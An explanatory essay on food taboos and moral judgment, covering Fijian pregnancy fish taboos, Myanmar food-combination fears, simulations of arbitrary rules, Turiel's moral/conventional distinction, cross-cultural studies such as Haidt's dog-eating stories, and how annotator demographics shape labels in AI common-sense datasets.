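A strong feeling about a food doesn't show whether the food is harmful. On Yasawa, a small island in Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid several sea animals that everyone else eats. Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied these taboos in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, in three villages of 100 to 250 people where reef fish are the main source of protein.

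The danger on Yasawa is ciguatera, a kind of fish poisoning. A microscopic sea organism produces the toxins, which build up along the food chain and usually reach dangerous levels only in large, often predatory fish. Nobody can recognise a poisonous fish without laboratory tests. The toxins can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once, and the worst symptoms lasted about a week.

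Interviewers asked mothers in the villages which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The list included five animals that the medical literature links to poisoning: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. For each of these, about nine in ten of the 70 women who answered about pregnancy said it was taboo. No other food reached 40%, and hardly anyone avoided staples such as yams and cassava. During breastfeeding, when women need more food, fewer avoided shark and turtle, the least toxic of the five. The share fell from 87% to 52% for shark and from 90% to 30% for turtle.

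The researchers then took the medical and reproductive histories of 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies. When the women were neither pregnant nor nursing, they had a 7% chance of fish poisoning in any given year. The annual rate was 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding, which is 39% and 61% lower. (Henrich and Henrich's abstract gives a reduction of 30% for pregnancy. This matches the rate for the last 28 weeks, after the months in which morning sickness puts many women off fish altogether.)

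Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that these figures do not prove that the taboos prevented poisonings. Nearly all the women kept the taboos, so the researchers could not compare them with pregnant women who ate everything. Pregnant women may also be more careful in other ways, and the rates depend on people's memories of past illnesses. But nursing mothers reported craving fish, so a poor appetite is unlikely to explain why they had the lowest rate.

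The study's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, gives the women's own reasons. They agreed that the forbidden foods would damage the health of the fetus or infant, but agreed very little about how. They avoided shark and turtle even though they did not count either among the "poison fish". Although 68% of mothers could name a case or two in which breaking a taboo had hurt a baby, many told the same few stories with different details, and it was often unclear whether they had seen the events themselves. When interviewers asked how they had learned what to avoid, 77% mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers, and only 4% any direct experience.

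In Fallon and Rozin's terms, the women refused moray eel because of danger rather than disgust. Moray is a prized catch that they ate at other times. Early in pregnancy they did feel disgust at certain foods, but these were not the taboo ones. When interviewers asked how they had learned to be disgusted, the women looked at them as if they were crazy, but the same question about the taboos did not puzzle them. They knew that somebody had taught them the taboos, so a learned rule does not always feel like a perception.

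Henrich and Henrich think selective copying explains how the villagers came to avoid the right fish when none of them knew the reason. A girl first learns from her mother and grandmother, who are close at hand and want her to do well. Later she may change her habits if respected older women behave differently. If women who avoid toxic fish tend to have healthier children, and other people admire and copy them for it, the avoidance will spread over generations without anybody working out why it helps. In two of the villages, 23% of women said they had learned taboos from "wise women" and 31% from elders. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not observe the taboos as they spread.

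Copying also produced some mistakes. About a fifth of the women avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic but look like morays. These women also differed from the majority more often on other foods, as the theory predicts for people who were taught unclearly and must guess from resemblance. More than a third of the women avoided octopus. Of 140 people asked to classify squid and octopus, 44% called them fish and 39% another sort of animal, which makes them similar to Douglas's creatures that fit no class. However, over 90% classed moray eels and sharks as fish, so awkward classification cannot explain the taboos that almost everyone kept.

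Copying without understanding can be wiser than experimenting. Bitter manioc, a root crop of the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia spend about a quarter of their day processing it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. A cook who only boiled the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent any immediate sickness, so she might reasonably conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. If she skipped them, her family could develop goitres or paralysed legs years later, and she would have little reason to blame the manioc.

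People seem to be inclined to copy in this way. In experiments where someone opens a puzzle box using some pointless steps, both children and adults tend to repeat those steps, even after the experimenter has told them not to. Henrich, in the University of Notre Dame extract, sees this as an adaptation to a world full of practices like manioc processing. But people who copy steps they can't explain will copy useless steps as well as useful ones.

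### How harmless pairs become deadly

Many kitchens in Myanmar have a poster listing foods that people should not eat together. Pork with curdled milk is supposed to cause diarrhoea, and pigeon with pumpkin is supposed to kill. These beliefs are at least eighty years old. In *Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin*, Sandberg and Fisher (2024) found no convincing evidence that any of the combinations is dangerous, although a few of the ingredients are harmful by themselves. They also could not trace the list to Indian, Chinese or Japanese ideas about food. They therefore asked how people could come to share such fears if there were no real danger to discover.

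They began with the arithmetic of one bad meal. Suppose that people know of 1,000 meals that included pigeon, and that cooks combine it at random with 50 other ingredients. About 20 of those meals will have included pumpkin as well. Now suppose that one diner fell ill after eating both. For a person who starts with no opinion about the risk, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence) gives this estimate of the probability that the food is safe on any one occasion:

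(safe meals + 1) ÷ (all meals + 2)

The illness lowers the estimate for pigeon from 1000/1001 to 1000/1002, a drop of about a tenth of a percentage point. It lowers the estimate for pigeon with pumpkin from 20/21 to 20/22, a drop of more than four points. The second drop is about 43 times as large because people have so little experience of eating the two together. Twenty meals are too few to support a firm conclusion, but people remember a death after a meal more easily than they remember how many meals the estimate is based on. When a three-year-old girl in China died in 2013 after eating persimmons and drinking milk, rumours apparently spread that persimmons were dangerous with milk, crab and other foods.

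Sandberg and Fisher next considered what copying would do by itself. In this version, each person believes that a food is either safe or unsafe and never changes their mind. From time to time a newborn replaces an old person and adopts a view at random, in proportion to the views of the people around them. If 70% of those people think the food is safe, the newborn has a 70% chance of thinking so too. Everyone eventually agrees, but which view they agree on is a matter of luck. Small communities reach agreement sooner. In a community of 100, a lone dissenter's view has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually being shared by everyone.

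The full simulation combined experience with copying. It had 100 people and 40 foods, and every food carried the same 1 in 1,000 chance of making someone ill. People tended to skip foods they considered risky. Anyone who fell ill greatly raised their estimate of the risk, and each day everyone told someone else their opinion of one food. A warning moved the listener's estimate 95% of the way towards the speaker's, whereas a reassurance moved it only 30%. Warnings could therefore spread quickly, and people who believed them seldom ate the food again, so they seldom learned that it was no riskier than the rest. The group developed a slowly changing pattern of feared and trusted foods.

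Partway through, Sandberg and Fisher added the equivalent of a poster by broadcasting one person's opinions to everyone each day. Each broadcast moved people's estimates only a tenth of the way, much less than a friend's warning did. But it moved everyone in the same direction at once, and people then repeated what they had heard to one another. Beliefs soon settled into a largely fixed pattern.

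Sandberg and Fisher describe this work as very preliminary. They chose a value for how much more persuasive warnings are than reassurances, rather than measuring it in Myanmar. Their printed formula for a safe meal also raises the estimate of risk when it should lower it. This is probably a misprint, but it needs checking before anyone builds on the simulation. The model shows that harmless foods could acquire a deadly reputation this way, but it cannot show that pigeon and pumpkin did.

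The Fijian mothers had hardly better evidence than the people in the simulation. They knew some alarming stories and many people who repeated the warning. Their rule was useful because some of the fish around Yasawa are toxic, which the stories reflected only loosely. Some warnings about combinations of foods are correct too. Ink cap mushrooms contain a substance that interferes with the body's breakdown of alcohol, so drinking a glass of wine with them can cause vomiting and a racing heart. Someone who knew no chemistry would find this warning no more plausible than the one about pigeon.

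### What silly rules might be good for

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019) that even a rule that protects nobody from poison may be indirectly useful. They call a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, though the people who follow it may consider it sacred.

A newcomer deciding whether to settle in a village needs to know whether the villagers would punish someone who robbed her. Robberies are rare, so waiting to see one would be slow and risky. But people eat and dress every day, so with enough rules about food and clothing she will soon see somebody break one. If the neighbours scold him, she learns that they notice violations and are willing to act, and can expect them to punish robbers too. If they shrug, she learns that they may not protect her, before anyone has robbed her.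 In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that arbitrary or "silly" rules made groups more robust and better able to adapt when something shook their members' confidence in enforcement.

The newcomer's reasoning is sound only if the villagers enforce both kinds of rule equally consistently. But they might mock a stranger for his hat and ignore it when the chief's son steals a goat.

Enforcing rules may also be a skill that people need to practise. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explored this idea with simulated foragers in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Each forager was a small neural network that began by acting at random, with no concept of a norm or a punishment, and learned by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. The foragers lived in populations of 12, and eight at a time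 moved around a two-dimensional world gathering coloured berries.

Each berry was worth four points. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating one, a forager began to earn only one point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had poisoned it. Foragers could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. Normally the forager who fired it lost 20 points and the target lost 35. But if the target had recently eaten a taboo berry, whoever hit it gained a net 15 points. The other foragers could recognise such a target because they saw it in a different colour, a change it could not see itself.

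The researchers compared three sets of rules. In one, no berry was taboo. In another, only the poisonous berry was taboo. In the last, the poisonous berry and a harmless one were both taboo, and eating either led to the same punishment.

The foragers never learned to avoid the poison when there were no taboos, but they did when eating it was taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poisoning. After the early stages of learning, groups with this taboo also earned more in total than groups without rules, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

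Surprisingly, adding the silly taboo helped further. When the researchers divided the training into ten periods, groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The order in which the foragers learned explains the advantage. They first stopped attacking innocent neighbours, then became good at catching offenders, and only then learned to leave taboo berries alone. A second taboo helped by giving them more offenders to practise on. In the later stages, foragers with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than foragers with one, despite having twice as many to avoid.

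Köster and colleagues also tested each forager alone in a room with a single berry or a single offender. Those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations that had only the important rule, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The link was weaker in the populations with the silly rule (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

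This does not show that human societies have pointless food rules because they train people to enforce the useful ones. The researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded the foragers generously for punishing offenders. They did not show how either the rules or the desire to punish could arise, and they say that higher group earnings do not prove that silly rules evolved for this purpose. The extra taboo helped only for part of the training. Its benefit came from the extra practice, so a second useful rule might have worked at least as well. Food was also so plentiful that giving up one harmless kind of berry made little difference to the foragers.

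The central assumption, that people who learn to enforce one rule become better at enforcing others, can be studied in humans. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* sets out a method for testing whether people who watch others punish certain violations work out general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations. But even if they do, villagers have more ways to punish than a population of 12 foragers with a single weapon. They can laugh at a man who eats the wrong fish and banish one who kills his neighbour, and skill at ridicule may not help them much with banishment.

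### What a learner can conclude from a rule

Someone who learns a food rule from other people usually can't tell which of these histories lies behind it. The lack of a visible reason, or a strange reason, is poor evidence that the rule is useless. The manioc cook who skipped a step because it seemed pointless would discover the harm too late. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* reports that fishing communities in Madagascar associate eating dolphin and moray eel in pregnancy with witchcraft, and say that a mother who eats crab may pass on the crab's excessive salivation to her baby. Yet such taboos may protect mothers and infants from danger, and moray is one of the fish that poison people in Fiji.

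A rule's age is no better as a guide. The Fijian taboos date back to at least the 1930s, when an ethnographer recorded similar ones at the other end of the archipelago, but the Myanmar beliefs may be about as old. Harmful rules can last too. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites evidence that pregnancy taboos on foods such as milk, eggs and fruit contribute to undernutrition in mothers and fetuses. A harmful rule dies out only if people notice the harm or copy those who escape it, and they may instead see evidence for the rule. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, some women blamed children's ringworm on fish, potatoes or peaches the mothers had eaten while pregnant. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* notes that research has established no link between the taboo foods and the harms the women feared.

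Henrich and Henrich needed medical research on marine toxins and records of who had fallen ill to find out whether the Fijian taboos protected anyone. Finding out how much a rule matters to the people who keep it takes different evidence, such as how they treat someone who breaks it. A list of forbidden foods contains neither kind of evidence. "No ink caps with wine" and "no pigeon with pumpkin" would appear there in much the same form, so an AI model that learned only from such lists could not distinguish which warning could prevent illness.

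## Moral rule, convention or taste

Tastes, conventions and moral rules differ in whom they apply to. A taste concerns only the person who has it, so someone who dislikes liver does not object when a colleague orders it. A convention applies only within a group that has adopted it, and the group could change it. Guests used to waiting for the host to start eating will happily start first in a house where nobody waits. People who hold a moral rule believe it applies to everyone, whatever any authority or custom says. A vegetarian who refuses liver because she believes killing animals for food is wrong thinks it is wrong in every country.

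Anyone planning a meal needs to know whether a guest refuses a food out of taste or on moral grounds. A guest who dislikes liver only needs a different dish, but a vegetarian may also object to other guests eating meat.

### Three questions about a rule

The usual way of telling these kinds of rule apart comes from the American psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began testing it on children in the 1970s. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, thought that children under about six consider an act wrong only because adults punish it, and so see all rules as alike. Turiel doubted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he took some features that philosophers had proposed as marks of a moral judgment and turned them into questions a small child could answer.

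In *The Righteous Mind*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives two typical stories that interviewers tell children. In one, a boy wears ordinary clothes to a school that requires a uniform. Most children say that he was wrong to do so, but children as young as five usually say it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if the school had no such rule. In the other story, a girl pushes a boy off a swing because she wants to use it. Nearly all children say that this would be wrong at any school, whatever the teacher said. When asked for reasons, children say that the boy on the swing got hurt, but for the uniform they mention rules, teachers and punishments.

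Researchers using this method therefore ask whether a rule holds elsewhere, whether it would still hold if an authority dropped it, and whether breaking it harms anyone or treats them unjustly. Turiel sorted the rules by the answers about place and authority. He expected harm to explain the sorting, because a fall from a swing hurts just as much if the teacher allowed it. Researchers have since found the same pattern in four-year-olds and in many countries and religions. Turiel's colleague Larry Nucci added a personal domain for acts that mainly affect the person who does them, which includes most matters of taste.

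The rule against chewing loudly is a convention, as the theory predicts. Slurping noodles is normal in Tokyo, a host anywhere can tell guests to ignore the rule, and the noise bothers people largely because they have learned to mind it.

A Spaniard who leaves pork because it is too fatty is expressing a taste, while an observant Jew who avoids it is following a religious rule. In 1993 Nucci and Turiel found that Orthodox Jewish children in the United States treated some of their religious rules like moral rules, in that no authority could cancel them, but also like conventions, in that they did not apply to everyone. A child who thinks about pork this way has a rule that fits neither category.

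A pet dog is an obvious victim if its owners kill it for food. But if a car killed it, the theory implies that people who see no harm in eating it should regard the meal as an odd custom at worst.

People may see eating human flesh as the clearest breach of a moral rule because they imagine a murder. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested cases that involved no killing. They asked participants in an online survey, most of them living in the United States, about societies whose members eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, and 74% said this was OK. Only 56% said the same about a small group of Americans with the same ritual in Northern California. Some people evidently applied the rule at home but not abroad, as they might with a dress code. However, respondents might have been far less tolerant of someone who ate a stranger's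 corpse out of curiosity than of mourners performing a solemn rite.

### Widows who eat fish

If Turiel is right, people everywhere should treat a harmless breach of a food rule as a breach of convention. Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller tested this in a study published in 1987. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), a reissue of their essay, compares two groups of adults and children aged five to thirteen. One group came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families, at opposite ends of the caste order, in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar in eastern India. The other came from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. Both groups judged 39 short cases about food, clothing, forms of address, sleeping arrangements, funeral rites and wife beating, among other topics.

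Indians and Americans agreed that a man who walked up to a sleeping dog and kicked it had done wrong, and both groups' answers to the follow-up questions fitted the moral pattern. They disagreed about a widow who ate fish two or three times a week, and about an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Americans saw nothing wrong in either case. The Indians considered both to be serious offences, and their answers again fitted the moral pattern. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a mere convention, because they saw the social order itself as a moral order.

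Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups had in effect judged different acts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that she might then have sex, offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. An American who believed that eating chicken could deny his father salvation would presumably not eat it either. On this view, Indians and Americans share a rule against harming others and disagree only about what does harm.

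The critics also questioned the method. Shweder's team had found little conventional thinking even in Chicago, whereas Turiel's studies of Americans had repeatedly found a great deal. One of the team's questions was whether someone should stop or punish the offender, which is a poor way to identify moral rules because people also punish breaches of convention.

The reply is hard to dismiss, since Shweder had reported the belief about the father's soul in an earlier paper. But it makes Turiel's theory much less informative. If offending a dead husband counts as harm, so do the illnesses, angry ancestors and damaged babies that people in many societies associate with forbidden food. To predict whether people consider a food rule moral, we would first have to learn what they believe about the food. The belief in harm may also have come after the rule. The mothers on Yasawa agreed that certain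 fish would damage an infant but disagreed about how, as we would expect if they had learned the rule before the reason.

Schein and Gray, in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, accept the broader meaning of harm. They argue that people perceive harm intuitively and by degrees, rather than establishing it objectively through reason, and condemn an act more strongly the more harm they perceive. This explains how the widow's fish can be harmful in Bhubaneswar and harmless in Chicago. An outsider therefore cannot predict how people will judge a meal by checking whether it physically hurt anybody.

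### The family that ate its dog

To answer Turiel's objection, researchers needed acts that people would find offensive but harmless. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wrote several stories about such acts. In one, a car kills a family's dog outside their home. The family have heard that dog tastes good, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner. In others, a woman cuts up her national flag for cleaning rags, and a man has sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking and eating it.

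The 360 participants lived in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities: Porto Alegre, in the wealthy and strongly European south, and Recife, in the poorer north-east. In each city the researchers interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from each of two social classes, high and low. The better-off adults were university students. The poorer ones included maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, night-school pupils in Recife, and passers-by outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia.

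After each story, interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. They also described two foreign countries, one where people often did this and one where they never did, and asked whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad. A participant who called one custom bad was treating the rule as universal. The adults gave the following answers about the dog story.

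| City | Custom is bad anywhere: poorer adults | Custom is bad anywhere: students | Stop or punish: poorer adults | Stop or punish: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 60% | 13% | 57% | 40% |
| Porto Alegre | 60% | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Philadelphia | 57% | 7% | 80% | 10% |

Social class mattered much more than nationality. Students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with poorer people living near their own campus. The city also mattered among children. Of the better-off children, 27% in Philadelphia thought the custom was bad anywhere, compared with 53% in Porto Alegre and 80% in Recife.

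Beliefs about harm do not explain these gaps. Only 23% of adults thought that eating the dog might harm the family, mostly by making them ill, and 10% named some other victim. Across all the stories, the class difference remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who found an act both harmless and offensive. The Philadelphia students were not less squeamish either. Adults in Philadelphia were more likely than adults in Brazil to say that the acts would bother them, but the students there were the least willing to condemn the acts. They seem to have felt disgust without treating it as a reason to call an act wrong.

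In the four most permissive groups, a belief that someone was hurt matched the judgment that an act was universally wrong in 66% of cases, and being bothered matched it in 55%. In the seven groups that condemned the acts most, being bothered matched it in 70% of cases and belief in harm in 56%. Some participants could only restate the rule, such as that it is wrong to eat your dog. One child hesitantly suggested that the pieces of flag might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues thought that people sometimes condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards. If so, the harms people described in Bhubaneswar may not have been their reasons for objecting to the widow eating fish.

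The study had weaknesses. The interviewers asked only one of Turiel's two sorting questions, leaving out whether an authority could make the act acceptable. Social class also overlapped with race and education. In Philadelphia, all the students were white and all the poorer participants were Black. Race cannot be the whole explanation, because everyone in the Porto Alegre sample was white and the poorer adults there were still far more likely than the students to call eating the dog a bad custom anywhere. But differences in education could account for much of the gap.

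In 2014 Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin offered a more contentious explanation. They found that Americans who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They speculated that Haidt's poorer participants had trouble reasoning about imaginary customs rather than different values. But they did not compare richer and poorer people, and Haidt's results give some reason to doubt their explanation. Only 10% of the poorer adults in Philadelphia said it was bad everywhere for pupils to ignore a school uniform. The poorer adults there could evidently imagine a country with different rules about clothes, but most of them still objected to people in such a country eating their dogs.

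Haidt and colleagues also included a man who washed his hands and then ate all his food with them, as a clear example of breaking a convention. Half of the poorer adults in Porto Alegre thought this was a bad custom for a country to have, though people in much of the world eat that way every day.

### When the tests disagree

Turiel's three questions are useful for sorting rules only if their answers usually agree. In 2002, the philosopher Shaun Nichols gave Americans a story about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. Participants tended to think this was wrong even if the hosts had said that anyone could spit at their table. But college students did not extend the rule to other places. Nichols concluded that a strong emotion such as disgust can make a rule of etiquette seem independent of authority, even if nobody gets hurt.

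Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment and asked participants whether the spitting had negatively affected anyone. 71% thought it had affected the other guests, and they were more likely to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. This supports Turiel, but the guests suffered only because they found spitting revolting. Their discomfort depended on what they had learned about table manners, unlike the pain of falling off a swing.

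Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues ran studies in Mongolia and China, published in 2016 and 2020, that avoided some of the problems in earlier work. They used stories like Haidt's, including one about eating a pet dog killed in a road accident. They also asked directly about harm and kept closely to Turiel's questions about authority and place. Participants gave moral answers about many acts they had called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these studies as a better challenge to Turiel than the earlier ones, but considers the matter unsettled until researchers do more work of this quality.

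Turiel had already met a similar problem in the United States. In a 1991 study by Turiel and two colleagues, many students said that incest was wrong in every country, regardless of the law. They rarely mentioned harm, and appealed instead to nature, religion or custom. Their judgment counted as moral under the questions about authority and place, but Turiel and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for clear cases of harm and injustice. They were free to define it that way, but interviews in Bhubaneswar or Recife could not then test whether all moral rules concern harm.

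Kelly and colleagues asked whether people always treat harmful acts as moral offences. Earlier researchers had relied on playground examples such as hair-pulling, and one used them even with imprisoned murderers. Kelly's team gave 1,635 adults a wider range of stories. When the law and the school's principal allowed a teacher to spank a disruptive pupil, 44% of participants said the spanking was OK, compared with 5% when both prohibited it. For a sergeant who physically abused trainee commandos in mock interrogations, the figures were 58% and 9%. Many participants also accepted whipping a drunken sailor on a ship 300 years ago but not on a modern one.

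Other psychologists disputed the study's methods and analysis, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended it in *On the Morality of Harm*. The spanking result is open to more than one reading, because a teacher who spanks a child against orders is also disobeying the principal, and people who approve of spanking may believe it does the child good. Even so, many participants let an authority settle whether a painful act was acceptable. In a later study of seven societies, Daniel Fessler and colleagues found that people judged harmful acts less severely when the acts had happened long ago or far away.

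### From convention to deference

Someone who accepted Turiel's theory might use it to decide how an AI assistant should treat food:

1. Food rules are conventions.
2. Conventions bind people only locally.
3. An assistant should therefore defer to local practice.

This conclusion follows only if we also assume that an assistant should enforce, or at least go along with, whatever rules bind people locally. The conclusion sounds tolerant and would be easy to apply. For example, the assistant would suggest pork in Madrid and leave it out in Karachi. Different people would have good reasons to reject different parts of this argument.

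A devout Muslim would deny that the ban on pork is a convention, because he believes that God made the rule and that no government or community can lift it. He would say that it applies to him in Madrid as much as in Karachi. He can hold this view without thinking that the ban also applies to his Christian neighbours.

Food rules often apply to people rather than places. A Hindu who avoids beef might accept that the rule belongs to her own community and that Texans do nothing wrong by eating steak. She would still consider herself bound by it after moving to Dallas, where an assistant that followed local practice would offer her brisket. Some food rules also depend on a person's position in the family, as the rule about widows and fish did. But most of Shweder's informants in Bhubaneswar would not have accepted that their food rules were conventions at all.

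An ethical vegetarian can agree that table manners and mealtimes are conventions, but not that eating meat is one. Her objection is that it causes harm, which is the central moral concern in Turiel's theory. A calf suffers just as much in a country where everyone eats veal. She wants to change local practice, so she would see an assistant that deferred to it as taking the other side.

A secular meat-eater living in Karachi could accept both premises and still resist the conclusion. He may agree that avoiding pork is a convention there but see no reason for an assistant to withhold a bacon recipe when he cooks at home. In Nucci's terms, he regards his diet as a personal matter. Whether a society's rules can bind people who do not share them is part of the dispute about moral relativism. He might also be less sure that food rules are conventions if he were served dog meat. Most of the Philadelphia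 students in Haidt's study did not call the custom of eating dogs bad everywhere, but 57% of the poorer adults nearby did.

The premise that food rules are conventions is also ambiguous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes between morality as what actually is good or bad and morality as what people judge to be so. The premise could therefore be about what food rules really are or about how people regard them. The studies in India, Brazil and Philadelphia show that many people do not regard their own food rules as conventions. No survey can establish that the rules really are conventions, and the Muslim and the vegetarian have arguments against that claim that cannot be settled by survey results. Similarly, the people who called eating the dog a bad custom in any country were treating the rule as universal, which psychologists count as a mark of a moral judgment, but this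 does not show that the family did anything wrong.

Children in many countries distinguish hitting someone from breaking a dress code, so the distinction between morality and convention is not a Western invention. People disagree about where the boundary lies, and food rules often fall close to it. Professors and students, who write and answer many of the questionnaires, tend to treat most food rules as conventions or personal choices. If developers labelled every food rule as a convention, their assistant would adopt that group's answer to a question on which its users disagree.

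Haidt and colleagues met this disagreement in pilot interviews, where many children insisted that breaches of convention, such as eating with one's hands, were wrong everywhere, however the interviewers worded the question. The researchers therefore added a warm-up. Interviewers told each child that some foreign customs were fine, using food habits as examples, and that others were bad, using slavery. They did not begin the main interview until the child had agreed on both points. Afterwards, 97% of the poorer children in Recife still said that people eating their dogs was a bad custom in any country.

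## How training data turns local judgments into common sense

The figure from Recife is informative because Haidt and colleagues recorded each child's city, age and social class along with the answer. People who build AI training datasets have often left such details out. A model trained on the answers alone can learn that eating dogs is wrong without learning who thinks so.

### A hundred annotators and one label

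Suppose that a developer is collecting everyday judgments and somebody writes "it is wrong to eat dog". The developer asks 100 annotators whether eating dog is acceptable. Of these, 80 come from Society A, where 5% of people accept it, and 20 come from Society B, where 90% do. If the annotators are typical of their societies, the number who accept it is:

(80 × 0.05) + (20 × 0.90) = 4 + 18 = 22

A majority vote therefore records "unacceptable", the same label the developer would have got by hiring all 100 annotators from Society A. Keeping the percentage instead can still mislead, because anyone who read that 22% of annotators accept eating dog would probably conclude that about a fifth of people do, which is true of neither society.

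Hiring more people from Society B would not solve the problem, because no mixture of annotators can produce a single label that is right for both societies. If each society supplied half of the annotators, 47.5% would accept eating dog and the label would still be "unacceptable". The label would change only if Society B supplied at least 53 of the 100 annotators, and it would then be wrong about Society A.

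Few developers can afford 100 opinions on every sentence. If they drew three annotators at random from this pool and took a vote, the label would be "acceptable" about 12% of the time. Someone checking the data later would probably take those labels for mistakes.

Developers may also discard examples on which annotators disagree too much. In the mixed group, 78% give the same answer, so a strict developer would drop the question about dogs. If every annotator came from Society A, 95% would agree, and the developer would keep it as a clear case of wrongdoing. The more alike the annotators are, the more of their local rules will pass this check.

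### Common sense from volunteers

Open Mind Common Sense, an early project from the MIT Media Lab, relied on volunteers instead of paid annotators. Its website invited anyone online to type in facts that everybody knows. Singh (2002) reported in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* that some 8,000 people had made about 400,000 contributions. They wrote in plain English, either freely or by completing sentences such as "A hammer is for ____" and "People want ____". The project assumed that every ordinary person has the common sense that computers lack. That assumption is reasonable for facts about hammers, but answers about what people want for lunch depend on who the site attracts. Singh sorted the contributions by type, such as causes, places and goals, not by who wrote them.

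Sister projects later gathered statements in Brazil and Mexico. *Can Common Sense uncover cultural differences in computer applications?*, by Anacleto, Lieberman and colleagues, compared what the volunteers in each country wrote about food, a frequent subject in the Brazilian database. These were some of the most common answers.

| Country | When people have lunch | When people have dinner | Typical breakfast | Typical lunch |
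|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11.30 am–1 pm | 6.30–8 pm | bread | rice and beans with meat, salad or egg |
| Mexico | 2–4 pm | 8–9 pm | tamales, or eggs in hot sauce | tacos, roast meat, chicken with mole |
| United States | noon–2 pm | 6–7 pm | bagels, pancakes | sandwiches, pizza, hamburgers, hot dogs |

The researchers used the databases in an experimental email program. When a user wrote to a foreign colleague about having dinner on Friday, the program displayed notes on what dinner meant in each country. It also matched statements that had the same form to produce analogies, such as "dinner is for Brazilians what lunch is for Mexicans".

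Keeping each country's data separate made these comparisons possible, but the program still gave one database priority. To work out which ideas were related to dinner, it first consulted the largest collection, which the researchers called the "standard" while conceding that it had "some cultural bias". They hoped to eventually replace it with a worldwide database without any culture-specific statements. Such a database could still include the fact that lemons are sour, but it would contain little about what to serve for dinner.

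Anacleto and colleagues warned that their volunteers' answers were plausible rather than accurate, and they had not formally tested the email program. Answers also varied within countries. In a later paper, *Recognizing Cultural Differences on Food*, Anacleto found that younger Brazilians mostly named basic foods such as rice and fish, while those over 60 described particular dishes. In *GlobalMind*, Chung built databases for various countries and languages, along with software to compare them.

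The volunteers mostly wrote about what people eat and seldom about what they refuse to eat. People in all three countries had little reason to write, for example, that dogs are not food. Escamoles, which are ant larvae, were among the foods Mexicans mentioned most, but they did not appear in the Brazilian or American lists. We cannot tell from this whether American volunteers found ant larvae disgusting or had never heard of them.

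### Rules for a five-year-old

Later researchers paid people to supply judgments as well as facts. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about 104,000 one-line situations and asked them to write the social rules each one brought to mind. More than half of the situations came from two Reddit forums, one where people confess things and another, called "Am I the Asshole?", where they describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The rest came from the American advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short everyday stories. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, including "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

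The instructions told workers to explain good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old, and to make each rule understandable without the situation that inspired it. This is a good way to bring out assumptions that adults don't normally mention, but it also discourages qualifications. An American mother who tells her son that "we don't eat dogs" is unlikely to add that people in some other countries do.

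Only 137 people did all of this work, averaging more than 2,000 rules each. Of these, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues acknowledged the limits this implied and restricted their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America. The studies they cited as evidence that norms vary included the one about the family that ate its dog.

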